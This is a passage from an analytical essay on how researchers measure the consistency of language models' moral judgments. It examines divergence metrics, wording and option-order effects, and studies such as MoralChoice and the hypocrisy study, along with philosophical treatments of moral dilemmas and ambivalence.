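The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions, but five paraphrases of a question produce five distributions. Moore and colleagues therefore find the centroid, the distribution closest on average to all five, and average the divergences between each of the five and the centroid.

Suppose a model flips completely, putting all its probability on "supports" under one wording and all of it on "opposes" under another. Write the first answer as P = (1, 0) and the second as (0, 1). The centroid is C = (½, ½). To compare P with C, let M be their average, (¾, ¼). Then, in bits:

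KL(P‖M) = log₂(1 ÷ ¾) ≈ 0.415

KL(C‖M) = ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) ≈ 0.208

JS(P, C) = ½ (0.415 + 0.208) ≈ 0.311

The second answer is equally far from the centroid, so the average is also about 0.31. The paper, however, gives the maximum for two options as about .46. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.216 instead of 0.311, and its square root is 0.46, which matches the paper's figure. The same method gives the paper's maximum of .56 for three options, as the square root of 0.318.

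The researchers therefore probably took square roots, although their formula doesn't include one. They may have used SciPy, a widely used Python library whose Jensen-Shannon function returns the square root and uses natural logarithms by default. The paper's appendix doesn't resolve the discrepancy. It describes the measure as exactly half the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence for two distributions. The ordinary divergence for a complete flip is 1 bit, so the measure would be 0.5, which matches neither 0.31 nor 0.46.

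Taking the square root never changes which of two divergences is larger, but it makes small ones look bigger, turning 0.01 into 0.1, for example. The percentage in a claim such as "Llama 3 is about 60% more inconsistent within a topic than its base version" (the model before fine-tuning) therefore depends on whether the researchers took the square root.

Both versions of the measure give the distance between distributions, but don't show whether two answers contradict each other. If "neutral" were added as a third option, a model that moved all its probability from "supports" to "neutral" would get the same score as one that moved it to "opposes", although only the second would have reversed its verdict. A model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability under every wording scores a perfect 0 without favouring either answer. If base models spread their probabilities more evenly than fine-tuned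 ones, this may partly explain why they scored as more consistent.

### Paraphrases and framings in 2026

More recent studies differ widely in how much wording seems to matter. At one extreme, Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge acts as permissible or not permissible, with and without extra reasoning before the answer. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, and in both modes each model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs.

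With only ten pairs, the results are imprecise. A model that gave matching verdicts on 80% of such pairs would still give matching verdicts on all ten about one time in nine. Madur puts the uncertainty on each rate at roughly 20 percentage points either way. He wrote the scenarios himself, without independent checks that the two wordings were equivalent, and the paper doesn't print the pairs. Many of the scenarios in the wider study are variations on famous philosophical cases, and he notes that the models may have learned the usual answers during training.

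At the other extreme, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of a vote in which people might die. They asked each model 20 times per description which option it would choose if it were a living person. The models chose option B in 4.3% of trials with the first description and 68.8% with the second. These figures count refusals and unclear replies as failures to choose B. Excluding those replies, the rates are 4.5% and 76.5%.

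Wang and Zhang call the two descriptions logically equivalent. Here is what each one states:

| Situation | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | You survive | You survive if most people choose B; otherwise your survival is only implied |
| You choose B, and fewer than half do | You die | You die |
| You choose B, and exactly half do | Your survival is only implied | Nothing stated |
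| You choose B, and more than half do | Your survival is only implied | Everyone survives |

The descriptions are therefore equivalent only if the reader fills the gaps in the natural way and ignores an exact tie. Wang and Zhang check the equivalence by comparing whether the chooser survives in each case, and by that standard the descriptions are nearly equivalent. But the first description states that A is safe and never mentions what happens to anyone else, while the second states that everyone survives if most people choose B and leaves the reader to work out that A is safe.

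Under the second description, models that reasoned before answering chose B in 25.4% of trials, compared with 81.1% for models that didn't. The comparison was exploratory, and the two groups may have contained different models. Still, one would expect this difference if reasoning helped models work out that A was safe, which many otherwise failed to do.

Even two fully equivalent descriptions might justify different choices by a person whose values stay the same. The best choice in this vote depends on what other people will do, and a person would naturally assume that the others had read the same description. If the description emphasizes that everyone can survive by choosing B, more people may choose B, and another vote for B could save them. If it emphasizes that A is safe, most people will probably choose A, and choosing B is likely to be fatal.

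### Why the results differ so much

Madur used ordinary paraphrases meant to keep the meaning fixed and asked for moral verdicts, while Wang and Zhang wrote their descriptions to emphasize different outcomes and asked for a choice. Wang and Zhang collected 3,280 replies about a single pair of descriptions. These can establish that this pair has a large effect, but not how often rewording changes a model's answers in general. Ten pairs give only a little more information about that.

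Differences between the models are a less likely explanation. Wang and Zhang found large shifts in most of the 11 model families they tested, including shifts of 62 percentage points for GPT models and 71 for Claude models. DeepSeek models shifted by only 10 points, which could easily be due to chance.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared small edits with larger changes of presentation in one study, using models from 2024 and 2025. Their small edits removed a sentence, changed an irrelevant detail or added one. These changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the researchers simply asked again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts survived all the small edits but changed with the point of view.

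Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories, and both judged that all of them preserved the core moral conflict, but the question had changed. The original posts asked whether the narrator was "the asshole", while the new first-person versions asked "Am I at fault?" A woman who forgets her sister's birthday is at fault, but few people would call her an asshole for it. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be correct answers to a different question. The first-person versions changed 21.3% of verdicts, and the third-person versions changed 27.3%. The third-person versions also lack signs of how the narrator feels about what happened, which can affect how much blame the narrator deserves.

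Comparisons between languages raise a similar problem, because translation also changes the wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to a political questionnaire in English, French and Spanish, first with the original statements and then with paraphrases. The answers still differed between languages, but paraphrasing changed the size of individual differences and sometimes their direction. A researcher who uses only one wording in each language can therefore mistake an effect of wording for an effect of language.

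### Diagnosing a stable wording effect

Suppose a model almost always answers "acceptable" to one wording of a question and "not acceptable" to another, even when researchers repeat each wording many times. The difference then comes from the wording rather than from random variation, and how to interpret it depends on whether researchers read the answers as assertions or as attitudes.

If the model's answers are treated as assertions, it contradicts itself when it gives conflicting answers to two wordings of the same proposition. But it may not have recognized that the wordings are equivalent. A voter who calls the estate tax fair and the death tax unfair, because he doesn't know they are the same tax, has still said two things that can't both be true, but his mistake is about what the names refer to.

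Researchers could look for this mistake by showing the model both wordings together and asking whether anyone could sensibly answer them differently. If it answers no but still gives opposite answers when given each question separately, there is a strong case that it contradicts itself. If it gives a difference, the researchers have to judge whether the difference is real, since it could be a made-up justification for the model's answers.

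On the attitude reading, the scorer has to identify what the model is for or against in each answer. If the model approves of a policy under one wording because it would help poor families, and disapproves of it under another because it would be expensive, the answers may express ambivalence, like that of someone who wants to accept a job for the salary and turn it down because of the commute. If each answer is instead an overall verdict on the policy, the scorer has better grounds for reporting an attitude conflict.

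This conflict can also depend on whether someone recognizes that the wordings are equivalent. On Schroeder's proposal, the voter is for supporting the estate tax and for not supporting the death tax. Nobody can do both, but the voter can't see this until he learns that they are the same tax. He is then like the person in Baker and Woods's example who intends two things that she believes she can't do together.

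A model's answers may change with the wording of a question because the model is adapting to the asker. For example, it might support a policy when the question uses a term favoured by the left and oppose it when the question uses one favoured by the right. If the terms mean the same thing, the two assertions may contradict each other, but they are poor evidence of conflicting attitudes to the policy, since a single stable tendency to agree with whoever is asking would produce both. Researchers could test for that tendency by keeping the loaded term and stating that the user holds the opposite political view. If the answer follows the stated view instead of the term, the model is probably responding more to the asker's politics than to the description of the policy.

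## Answers that change with option order or on repetition

A model can give different verdicts on an identically worded question. One cause is chance. A language model gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the software always picks the most probable word, and at 1 it picks each word with the probability the model gave it. At temperature 1, a model that gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.7 and "not acceptable" a probability of 0.3 will answer "not acceptable" about three times in ten.

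Another cause is the layout of the options. A model may favour whichever option comes first, or whichever is labelled "B", so that its verdict changes when researchers swap the options. This order effect is systematic, so repeating the same prompt doesn't average it away.

A model's answer that changes with option order or on repetition is not, by itself, evidence of a contradiction or an attitude conflict. A voter who knows nothing about two candidates for county treasurer might toss a coin or tick the first name on the ballot. Another toss or another ballot order might have changed her vote, but she doesn't believe that each candidate is better than the other, and she isn't torn between them.

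But if she claimed to have a firm preference and still ticked whichever name came first, we would doubt that she had one. Similarly, if the order of the options decides a model's answer to a question on which it supposedly has a settled view, this suggests that the model has no view on the question, rather than two opposed ones.

### A calculation with two orders

Suppose a researcher asks whether an act is acceptable, listing "acceptable" first in one version of the prompt and second in the other. Let p be the probability that the model answers "acceptable" in the first version, and q the probability in the second. If the researcher takes one answer from each version, the probability that they disagree is

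D = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If p and q are both 0.5, D is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the answers disagree half the time even though the order makes no difference. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.05, D is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905.

Researchers often average over both option orders to cancel any order effect. A model that answers almost entirely by position then averages 0.5, the same as a model that is evenly split in either order.

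Asking each version more than once separates the two cases. Two answers to the first version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers to the second with probability 2q(1 − q). If W is the average of these, then

D − W = (p − q)²

The disagreement between orders exceeds the disagreement within them by the square of the difference that the order makes.

| p; q | Average | Disagreement within an order (W) | Disagreement between orders (D) | Excess |
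|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5; 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.95; 0.05 | 0.5 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 81 points |
| 0.95; 0.6 | 0.775 | 29% | 41% | 12 points |
| 0.95; 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0 |

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random variation but can make a small order effect look large. If p is 0.51 and q is 0.49, the model always answers "acceptable" in one order and "not acceptable" in the other.

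### MoralChoice

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023), an influential survey, tried to measure these things separately. It tested 28 models, including GPT-4, on the 1,367 scenarios in its MoralChoice dataset. Each scenario offers two actions. In 687 of them, one action is clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. In the other 680, neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to die.

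The researchers asked about each scenario in six forms, using three phrasings, each with the actions in both orders. The model had to answer "A" or "B" in one phrasing, repeat the action it would choose in another, and say whether it would prefer one action to the other in the third.

The researchers defined the probability of a choice as the total probability of all replies that express it, so "A" and "I would choose option A" count as the same choice. Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so they estimated these by sampling at temperature 1. They took ten answers per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones, then averaged the results over the six forms.

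Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the answers to each form, averaged over the forms. For two actions, one with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One score is 0 if the model always chooses the same action and 1 if it is evenly split. The consistency score is 1 minus a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the probabilities for each form of the question lie from the average over all forms.

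The two measures add up to the model's overall uncertainty, since the entropy of the averaged probabilities equals the average entropy within forms plus the divergence between forms. In the two-order example, the overall entropy is 1 bit whether p and q are both 0.5 or are 0.95 and 0.05. All of it comes from variation within each order in the first case, while in the second 0.29 bits come from that variation and 0.71 bits from the difference between orders.

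Scherrer and colleagues found that most models chose the sensible action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones, though a few, including GPT-4, had clear preferences even there. Some models were certain within each question form but inconsistent across forms, which Scherrer and colleagues consider hard to interpret. Some small OpenAI models behaved this way in the clear scenarios, partly because their choices depended on the order of the actions. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, give the example of a model that always chooses the first option, and suggest that it may be responding mostly to something other than the question's meaning.

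Ten samples are too few to measure small differences between forms. Even if a model has a 0.5 probability of giving a particular answer in each of two forms, ten samples of each will give different counts of that answer 82% of the time. Chance therefore makes uncertain models look less consistent than they are.

The researchers also recorded a probability of 0.5 whenever a model gave no valid answer to a form, which makes an abstention look like an even split. They reduced refusals by telling models not to say they couldn't answer moral questions. But a model that answers only because of that instruction may have no preference between the actions.

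### The Saarland study

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) shows how badly an order effect can mislead researchers. It re-examines a study in which Takemoto gave language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment on public opinion about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, a car's brakes fail and the model has to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", which spare different groups. Takemoto reported that most models, like most people, preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

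Oh and Demberg reproduced the results for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" while keeping the same 50,000 scenarios. The model almost always chose "(B)" or gave an invalid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

The program that generated the scenarios hadn't balanced the two cases, which helps explain the reversal. Among the scenarios about age, choosing the first case favoured the old 6,385 times and the young 2,071 times, and choosing the second did the opposite. A model that always chose the second option would therefore seem to prefer the young about three to one, even if it ignored the scenarios.

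The researchers then balanced the scenarios and tested more models. They also ran a control in which one case kills a group of people and the other spares them:

| Model | Changed with (A)/(B) labels | Changed with labels swapped | Changed with scenarios swapped | Control correct (Case labels; A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 65% | 52% | 91%; 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 10% | 78% | 90%; 89% |
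| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 39% | 43% | 98%; 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 37% | 19% | 99.7%; 97.7% |

Each change is relative to the answers to the original prompt, which labels the scenarios "Case 1" and "Case 2". Swapping the labels puts "Case 2" before "Case 1" without moving the scenarios. Swapping the scenarios leaves the labels in place.

Comparing the two swaps can show whether a model favours a label or a position. A model that always chose "Case 1", wherever it appeared, would choose a different scenario after either swap, while one that always chose the first position would do so only when the scenarios moved. Mistral's rates of 10% and 78% fit a preference for a position much better, although Oh and Demberg conclude that it favours a particular label.

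The change rates also include some random variation, because the researchers sampled at temperature 0.6. Their comparison doesn't include repeating the original prompt, so we can't subtract this variation. A model that guessed at random would change half its answers, which is close to two of the three rates for Llama 2.

Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about language models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". This is convincing for Takemoto's results on Llama 2, since unbalanced scenarios and a preference for one label can make a model appear to have values when it has none. But the conclusion goes too far as a claim about language models in general.

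Their own results for Llama 3.1 70B show why. They used scenarios that isolated one difference at a time, and compared the model's answer to the original prompt with its answers after swapping the two options, once with each set of labels. The three answers failed to agree in 4% of scenarios for humans versus pets, 16% for more versus fewer lives and 76% for men versus women, close to the 75% expected from three coin tosses. So the model preferred humans to pets quite reliably, as Takemoto reported of most models, and chose between men and women more or less at random.

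Oh and Demberg treat the inconsistency as a failure of moral reasoning. But someone who thinks men's and women's lives matter equally has no moral reason to prefer either option. If she has to choose, she might as well toss a coin or take the first.

### Whether an order effect expresses indifference

*Utility Engineering* (2025) defends a general version of this idea, that models use order effects to express indifference when they have to choose. A model with no preference might always answer "A", and averaging over both orders turns this into an even split. As evidence, the paper reports that models' choices fit a consistent set of preferences much better after averaging. However, averaging cancels any pull towards the first or second option, whatever causes it, so the better fit doesn't show that indifference causes the order effects.

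The pull may instead be a habit unrelated to preferences. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a study of how models trade off price against other features, interprets order effects this way. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, whereas GPT-4o showed little or no order effect. It seems unlikely that Llama was indifferent between every pair of options regardless of price.

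Scenarios with a clear right answer help test whether indifference explains a model's unstable choices. In Oh and Demberg's control scenarios, one option killed people and the other spared them. With "(A)" and "(B)" as labels, Llama 2 chose correctly in only 53% of these. Anyone who understood the question and cared about the answer would not be indifferent, so Llama 2's preference for "(B)" must have another cause. With the original prompt, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly more than 97% of the time under either set of labels, so indifference is a more plausible explanation of its unstable choices between men and women.

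Researchers can also let models say that they have no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and included "Equal Preference" and "Depends" among the possible answers. Each model chose one of these two between 48.2% and 100% of the time. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked a model to compare the value of lives in different countries. The model noticeably favoured some countries when the scale had no neutral midpoint, and gave significantly different answers when it had one.

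These results show that a forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference, but they don't show that the models were indifferent. A model may answer "depends" because the question leaves out something important, or because the model tends to choose whichever answer sounds most cautious.

### Order effects in 2026

Newer models still show order effects, but the size of these effects varies a great deal. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small ones. The main exception was GPT-5 mini, whose answers shifted by up to 23.3 percentage points towards the last-listed option in yes-or-no questions, but by up to 15.8 points towards the first-listed option when it restated its view in its own words. So a model may not consistently favour either the first or the last option.

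Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less stability. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, pairs of sentences describing moral violations and asked which was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being, at six levels of severity. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

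For each model and level of severity, the choices either produced a ranking of the principles or formed a pattern that ruled out any ranking. Reversing the order of the sentences changed the ranking or pattern in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm worst in one order and second from last in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders in three of its six cases.

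The figure of 26 out of 30 makes the effect sound more uniform than it is. Each ranking depends on 21 comparisons, and moving a single near-tie from just above 50% to just below is enough to change it. The models also answered without reasoning first, because the researchers needed the probabilities of the first word.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models produced almost the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate rankings. Averaging hid the order effects, and perhaps also legitimate differences between mild and severe violations.

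*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows where order effects are likely to appear. Huang asked ten recent models about 20 moral dilemmas in more than 1.35 million separate requests. He varied the position of the options, their labels and whether he asked about approving or opposing a course of action. The models also rated each course separately on numerical scales, so he could estimate their views without making them choose between two options.

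Huang found that these biases almost disappeared on dilemmas where a model clearly favoured one course, and were largest where it was close to a tie. He describes this with a formula. Let θ be how strongly the model favours a course, m the pull of the layout, and s how gradually its choices respond to θ. Then the probabilities of choosing the course in the two layouts are

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))

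q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

A pull that decides the answer when the model has no preference has little effect when the preference is strong. With θ and m measured in units of s, θ = 0 and m = 2.94 give p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, as in the earlier example. With the same pull but θ = 6, p is above 0.999 and q is about 0.955.

A model can therefore show a large order effect on a hard dilemma and still have settled views on other questions. A small effect may only mean that the researchers chose easy questions. The effect is the strongest evidence against a settled view when it reverses an answer supported by other evidence of the model's view, such as its ratings of each course of action or its free-text decisions. Huang found that the ratings and free-text decisions agreed fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.87.

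### Separating the sources of a change

The calculation with two orders suggests how to design a consistency evaluation. Researchers should run each prompt many times unchanged, or read the probabilities directly, to measure how much the verdict varies. They can then change only the order or the labels and see whether verdicts differ more between versions than within them. They should report the size and direction of this difference separately from the average over both orders, which conceals it.

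Scorers should compare different wordings or related questions only after this, using answers averaged over both option orders. Suppose the average probability of "acceptable" is 0.9 under one wording and 0.2 under another. Scorers then need to diagnose whether the difference is a contradiction, an attitude conflict or ambivalence. If the average is 0.5 under both wordings because the model chooses by position each time, there is no difference between the wordings to diagnose.

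van Nuenen and Sachdeva did part of this by judging the unaltered dilemmas three times. Depending on the model, the repeated verdicts disagreed for 4% to 13% of dilemmas. The researchers also varied how they asked for a verdict, for example by requesting the explanation first or moving the instructions. Structured formats agreed with each other only 67.6% of the time, which chance can't easily explain.

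Balancing the order doesn't remove every effect of the format. In Huang's study, GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias when he reversed ordinary yes-or-no questions. But when he used neutral labels and balanced both labels and positions, it still tended to affirm whatever the question proposed. When asked separately, such a model may affirm both that it approves of an act and that it opposes it. A scorer might report an attitude conflict, although a tendency to affirm would explain both answers.

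### Whose contradiction is it?

A critic might object that the cause of a changed answer is irrelevant. Someone who asserts that euthanasia is wrong and later asserts that it is not has contradicted himself, even if he was drunk the second time. The critic would say the same of a model that reverses its answer when the options are reordered.

The critic is right that the cause doesn't affect whether the two sentences contradict each other. But two sentences can contradict each other without any speaker contradicting themselves. If one nurse on a medical helpline tells a caller to take a pill with food, and another nurse tells the next caller to take it on an empty stomach, at least one of them is wrong and the helpline should fix the problem, but neither nurse has contradicted herself. To apply the critic's point to a language model, we have to decide what corresponds to the nurse and what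 to the helpline.

If consistency is judged within a single output, a bare "wrong" can't be inconsistent, but an output that affirms both verdicts can. If it is judged across a conversation, the model's earlier answer is normally part of the text it responds to. A model that calls an act wrong and then, without explanation, calls it not wrong has therefore departed from an answer it had already given in that text. The critic's objection is strongest in this case, at least if the model can assert things at all.

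Most of the evaluations in this section don't test whether a model contradicts itself within one conversation. Scherrer and colleagues cleared the context before every question, and Huang sent each request separately, so a model that gave two opposed verdicts couldn't see either one when it gave the other. Shi and Scherrer acknowledge that people often use models in longer dialogues, but their survey considered only isolated questions. We therefore can't infer from a high flip rate between separate requests how often a user will see a model contradict itself in one conversation.

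Researchers could measure consistency by asking both versions of a question in the same conversation. But the model might then repeat its first answer just because that answer appears earlier in the conversation, which would make the model look more consistent without showing that it had a settled view beforehand.

The critic can reply that the model is the right unit, since its weights are the same in every conversation. The comparison with two nurses is then misleading, and a better one might be a single nurse who forgets every call. If she gives opposite advice to two callers, she has said inconsistent things, but whether she accepts both pieces of advice depends on why she gave them. If she read out whichever leaflet was on top of the pile, she may accept neither. The cause also matters for a model, because the scorer is using its outputs as evidence of what it accepts or favours.

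If two people ask a chatbot whether to help a dying parent end their life, and get opposite answers because their apps list the options in different orders, the chatbot is unreliable in a way that could do serious harm. A researcher can report this unreliability without deciding whether the chatbot contradicted itself.

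## Opposed verdicts on principles and cases

Some opposed verdicts persist when the questions are repeated, reworded and reordered, so chance and layout don't explain them. A model may reliably answer that honesty matters a great deal but also reliably approve of a particular lie. Or it may answer that someone is required to do each of two things when she can only do one. These answers may still be consistent, since people with coherent values also face hard choices and make exceptions.

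### When two duties collide

Suppose a woman has promised to drive her brother to hospital for an operation, and has promised a friend that she will testify at the friend's trial. The court then moves the trial to the day of the operation. She seems to be required to drive her brother and also required to testify, although she can't do both.

Standard deontic logic doesn't allow this. If she must testify, and testifying means not driving, then she must not drive. So driving is both obligatory and forbidden, which breaks the axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted:

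O(A) → P(A)

Given how the logic defines permission, this is equivalent to:

not (O(A) and O(not A))

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams argued that conflicts of obligation are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. Someone who finds that two of her beliefs can't both be true has a reason to think one is false, and once she decides which, she stops believing it. But someone who can't satisfy both of two desires may go on wanting the thing she gave up. Similarly, if the woman testifies, she may rightly regret letting her brother down and feel that she owes him something, since her decision doesn't show that her promise to him never counted.

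Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), argued that a set of principles is consistent if someone could obey all of them in some possible circumstances. She gives the example of a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules give opposite results when a red king meets a black three, but two players might get through a whole game without that happening. By this standard, "keep your promises" is a consistent principle even though it is sometimes impossible to follow.

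This is a rather low standard. "Always lie to your patients" and "never lie to your patients" meet it, because someone with no patients obeys both. But Marcus seems right that one collision between two principles doesn't make them inconsistent. If a model endorses both honesty and kindness, and the two call for telling a dying patient's family different things, a scorer hasn't found a fault in the model.

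### What it costs to drop the axiom

A philosopher who accepts that the woman faces a real dilemma can't just delete the axiom and keep the rest of the logic. The standard system includes a rule, usually called agglomeration, that anyone required to do A and required to do B is required to do both. The woman would then be required both to drive and not to drive. In this system, whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory, and anything follows from a contradiction, so she would be required to do everything.

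Agglomeration leads to a false conclusion even without that last step. If she is required to do both, and people are only required to do what they can, then she can do both, which is false. Williams therefore rejected agglomeration.

But we use agglomeration all the time. Suppose a nurse must either phone or visit each patient after an operation, and must not visit anyone while she has flu. We combine these requirements into one and infer from it that she must phone while she has flu. Someone who rejects agglomeration has to justify this conclusion another way, perhaps by allowing people to combine requirements only when they are compatible.

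Without the axiom, scorers couldn't flag a model for calling one act both "required" and "wrong", because the model might be describing a dilemma. They could still flag it for calling an act both "wrong" and "not wrong", and they could use the definition of permission to check whether it is describing a dilemma. If the woman is required to drive her brother and required not to, neither option is permitted, and she does wrong either way. A model's answers are therefore contradictory if one is that she must drive him and another is that she may testify instead, whether or not dilemmas are possible.

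### Dilemmas without assertions

On Schroeder's proposal, "wrong" expresses being for blaming, so a person can consistently condemn both an act and its omission, which allows for dilemmas. For example, "she must drive him" expresses being for blaming her if she doesn't, and "she must not drive him" expresses being for blaming her if she does. A harsh enough family could hold both attitudes.

However, this depends on the word "blaming", which Schroeder chose only as a concrete example. If calling an act "wrong" instead expresses being for avoiding it, dilemmas become inconsistent, because nobody can avoid both driving and not driving. Schroeder presents this as a strength of his framework, since philosophers can use it whether they accept or reject dilemmas. Those who want to keep "blaming" and rule out dilemmas can assume that it is impossible to blame someone both for doing a thing and for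 not doing it, though Schroeder finds this assumption a little too strong to be plausible.

Expressivists probably have less freedom than this suggests, because the choice between blaming and avoiding is partly a claim about psychology. If people who call something wrong are expressing being for blaming, it should puzzle us when someone says that eating meat is wrong but never blames anyone for eating it. If they are expressing being for avoiding, it should puzzle us less, since she may only be talking about how she plans to live. Choosing an attitude just to get the preferred logic would be ad hoc, so expressivists should choose the one that best fits how people speak and behave, and then accept what it implies about dilemmas.

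### Ambivalence and a hedged answer

Ambivalence is having attitudes both for and against the same thing, usually in different respects. A parent might favour closing the village school because the building is unsafe, but also oppose it because the children would then spend two hours a day on a bus. There is nothing wrong with holding both attitudes, and if the school closes, she may reasonably feel relieved and sorry at once.

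If she instead had settled on both approving and disapproving of the closure, all things considered, she would have no usable view about what the village should do. This attitude conflict would be a fault. Someone still making up her mind doesn't have this fault, because she has no settled overall attitude yet.

Many hedged answers from language models look like ambivalence. Suppose a user asks whether to tell his mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband will be home soon, and a model writes:

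> It would spare her fresh grief. It would also deceive someone who trusts you. Many families decide that comfort matters more.

The first two sentences give one consideration for the lie and one against it, so at most they express ambivalence. The third reports what many families decide, without saying that they are right. A scorer should record an abstention, but a coder who searches for approving and disapproving phrases might record two opposed verdicts.

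If the model adds "on balance, I would tell her he's coming", its overall verdict favours the lie, which is still consistent with its remark about deception. The scorer would have grounds to report an attitude conflict only if the model also gave an overall verdict against the lie in the same circumstances. The answer may not show ambivalence either, since a model can list what people usually consider without being for or against anything.

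### The hypocrisy study

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models judge particular cases by the values they endorse in general. It used two instruments that psychologists developed for people. Both are based on moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgments by a few basic values, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

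The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 scored items about general values. In one, respondents rate how relevant it is to right and wrong whether someone acted unfairly. The Moral Foundations Vignettes describe 68 concrete acts, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in a final exam, and respondents rate how wrong each one is from 1 to 5.

The researchers gave both instruments to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in a single conversation, 100 times in each order. They also tried Gemini Pro and Llama 2 but couldn't get enough usable answers. They call an answer hypocritical if it endorses a value in the abstract but conflicts with that value in a specific case. For example, someone who rates fairness as highly relevant but cheating as not at all wrong would be a hypocrite.

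They first calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to items about the same value rise and fall together. Then they calculated R², the share of the variation in the vignette ratings that the questionnaire scores could explain. For people, they used results from earlier studies.

| | Alpha, questionnaire | Alpha, vignettes | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
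| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.04 to 0.10 |

The alphas are averages across values, and each R² range covers the different kinds of vignette. People's scores for a value consistently helped predict how harshly they judged violations of it, but the models' scores mostly didn't. Nunes and colleagues conclude that both models behaved hypocritically.

R² measures whether runs with higher fairness scores also judged unfair acts more harshly than other runs did, rather than hypocrisy as they define it. The measure works for people because their values differ. But suppose a model chose randomly between 4 and 5 when rating fairness on the questionnaire and, independently, between "very wrong" and "extremely wrong" when judging cheating. No run would be hypocritical, yet R² would be about zero.

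Claude's alpha of 0.91 indicates that the real runs differed in more than random ways, with Claude rating many vignettes more harshly in some runs than in others. But Claude wrote all 68 ratings in one reply, so it may have kept to whatever part of the scale it started with. The researchers could have looked for hypocrisy by counting the runs in which Claude rated a value as highly relevant and then rated clear violations of it as not wrong, but their main analysis doesn't include this count.

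### What a charge of hypocrisy assumes

Even a clear gap between a model's general answers and its verdicts on cases might not be hypocrisy. If the answers are read as assertions, "fairness is highly relevant" and "this copying isn't wrong" can both be true, because a relevant consideration isn't always decisive. They contradict each other only if we add a premise, such as that unfair acts of this kind are always wrong.

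A contradiction between a model's verdicts on a principle and a case wouldn't be enough to make it a hypocrite either. We normally call people hypocrites when they pretend to have values they lack, or excuse in themselves what they condemn in others. A judge who sincerely believes in equal treatment but gives two similar thieves very different sentences is inconsistent, but she isn't pretending. On the assertion reading, a scorer who calls a model a hypocrite has to assume that it has beliefs and that it claims to believe things it doesn't. On the attitude reading, the scorer has to assume that the model expresses approval of fairness without approving of it, in order to seem fair.

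Nunes and colleagues admit that their definition of hypocrisy is largely stipulative, and that models probably don't engage in deception. The remaining mismatch between general and particular answers may well matter to someone who uses a model's stated values to predict its verdicts, but "hypocrisy" suggests a motive for which the study has no evidence. The vignettes also cover only other people's conduct, so they can't show whether a model excuses its own.

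### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which economists infer from people's choices. Gu, Wang and Han applied this distinction to language models in *Alignment Revisited* (2025). They wrote 23 general questions about matters such as morality, risk and fairness, each in 11 wordings, and 124 specific questions that raised the same matters in concrete situations.

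Their main measure, the deviation, is the difference between how often a model chose its favoured principle in general questions and how often its specific choices fitted that principle. If a model chose the principle in 9 of 11 general questions and 5 of its 10 specific choices fitted it, the deviation is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the moral questions alone, it was 0.24 and 0.42 respectively.

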